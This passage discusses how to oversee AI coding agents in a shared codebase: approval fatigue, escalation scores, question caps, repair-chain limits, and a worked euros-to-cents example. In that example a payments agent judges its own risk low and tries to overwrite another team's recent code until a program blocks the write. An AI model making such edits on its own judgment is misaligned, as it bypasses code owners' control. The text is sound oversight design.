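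These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers. Records of actual use are consistent with them but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Most requests may be harmless, though the company also says that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the classifier has replaced permission requests by default on several plans.

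Careless approval lowers $d$ in the decision rule. If an overloaded owner catches 10% of bad edits instead of 80%, asking about the shared function saves only €10, no more than it costs. Unnecessary questions can therefore make the necessary ones less useful.

The simplest way to keep the number of questions down is to group them by cause. If one change of unit breaks twenty callers, twenty agents may ask the accounts team the same question. If the 300 daily questions came from 60 causes and each grouped question took 15 minutes, answering them would take 15 hours instead of 50. Notices that don't block anyone can wait for a daily summary.

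Owners can also reserve their attention for riskier changes. *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* proposes a score that adds points for each top-level folder a change touches, for sensitive files, and for missing or inactive owners. A score of four brings in a second reviewer, and a score of seven brings in a central team. The refunds pull request that edits `accounts/balance.py` would get two points, one each for the payments and accounts folders. The accounts team would still have to review it, but the score would not show that the edit changes every balance by a factor of 100. The post reports no test of the score, but it sensibly recommends attaching the reasons for each escalation to the pull request and warns that people will ignore a system that escalates too much.

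Capping the number of questions an agent may ask can work well, at least in customer service. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to one to three questions per task. They measured the burden on users with a score that gives extra weight to questions that are hard to read or unnecessary. Across eight models, the caps reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, while agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they reached with unlimited questions. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. The study used simulated users and involved no code.

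In that design, once an agent had used up its questions, the program refused any more and the agent carried on without an answer. That would be dangerous here, so an agent that has used up its questions to the accounts team should leave the team's code alone until the next day.

The study's test for a useful question transfers better. The answer must be missing from the conversation, impossible for the agent to look up, necessary for the task, and something the person can supply. "Who else calls `get_balance`?" fails because the agent can search the code. "Will it keep returning cents?" passes the first time an agent asks it. Once the accounts team answers, the company should write the unit into the interface contract so that no agent has to ask again.

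A limit on chains of repairs would catch the cases in which agents keep reacting to one another. In the earlier model, a chain averaged ten writes when each write led to 0.9 more. Suppose agents may repair a failure and then repair what that repair breaks, but must hand over anything further. The average falls to

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 = 2.71 \text{ writes},$$

with $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ hand-overs for every original change. That would be a heavy load. In a codebase where each write leads to only 0.6 more, the same limit produces 0.22 hand-overs. To apply it, the company would have to record which change prompted each repair.

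### The change of unit under these rules

Suppose the accounts agent switches `get_balance` from euros to cents at 10:00. The code declares no types, so the program doesn't detect the contract change, and the change merges. At 10:20 the payments test fails. The payments agent reruns it on the latest version, where it fails again, and drafts an edit that makes `get_balance` return euros. The agent estimates a 0.5% chance that the edit is bad, which is low enough by its own calculation to go ahead. The program blocks the write because the edit restores code that the accounts team replaced that morning.

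At 10:25 the payments agent sends its hand-over to the accounts agent, which still has the task about rounding errors. The accounts agent replies at 10:32, confirming that the accounts team wants cents. The payments agent then removes its multiplication by 100, which brings the charge back to €12.50 without anyone in accounts or payments having to make a decision.

The hand-over also lists `reports/unpaid.py`. No agent is working on reports, so the program sends the notice to a person on the reports team. That person sees a debt of €1,250.00 that should be €12.50, holds back the monthly list and approves a small fix the next morning.

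If the accounts agent hadn't answered, the payments agent would have offered a patch at 10:40 and asked a person on the accounts team at 11:40. It could have kept working on refunds in the meantime. The failing test would have kept the payments module from going live, so no customer would have paid too much.

If the faulty version were already live, waiting an hour could be very expensive, so the person on call should roll the whole program back to its last working release. That stops the overcharging within minutes and leaves the accounts team to choose between cents and euros.
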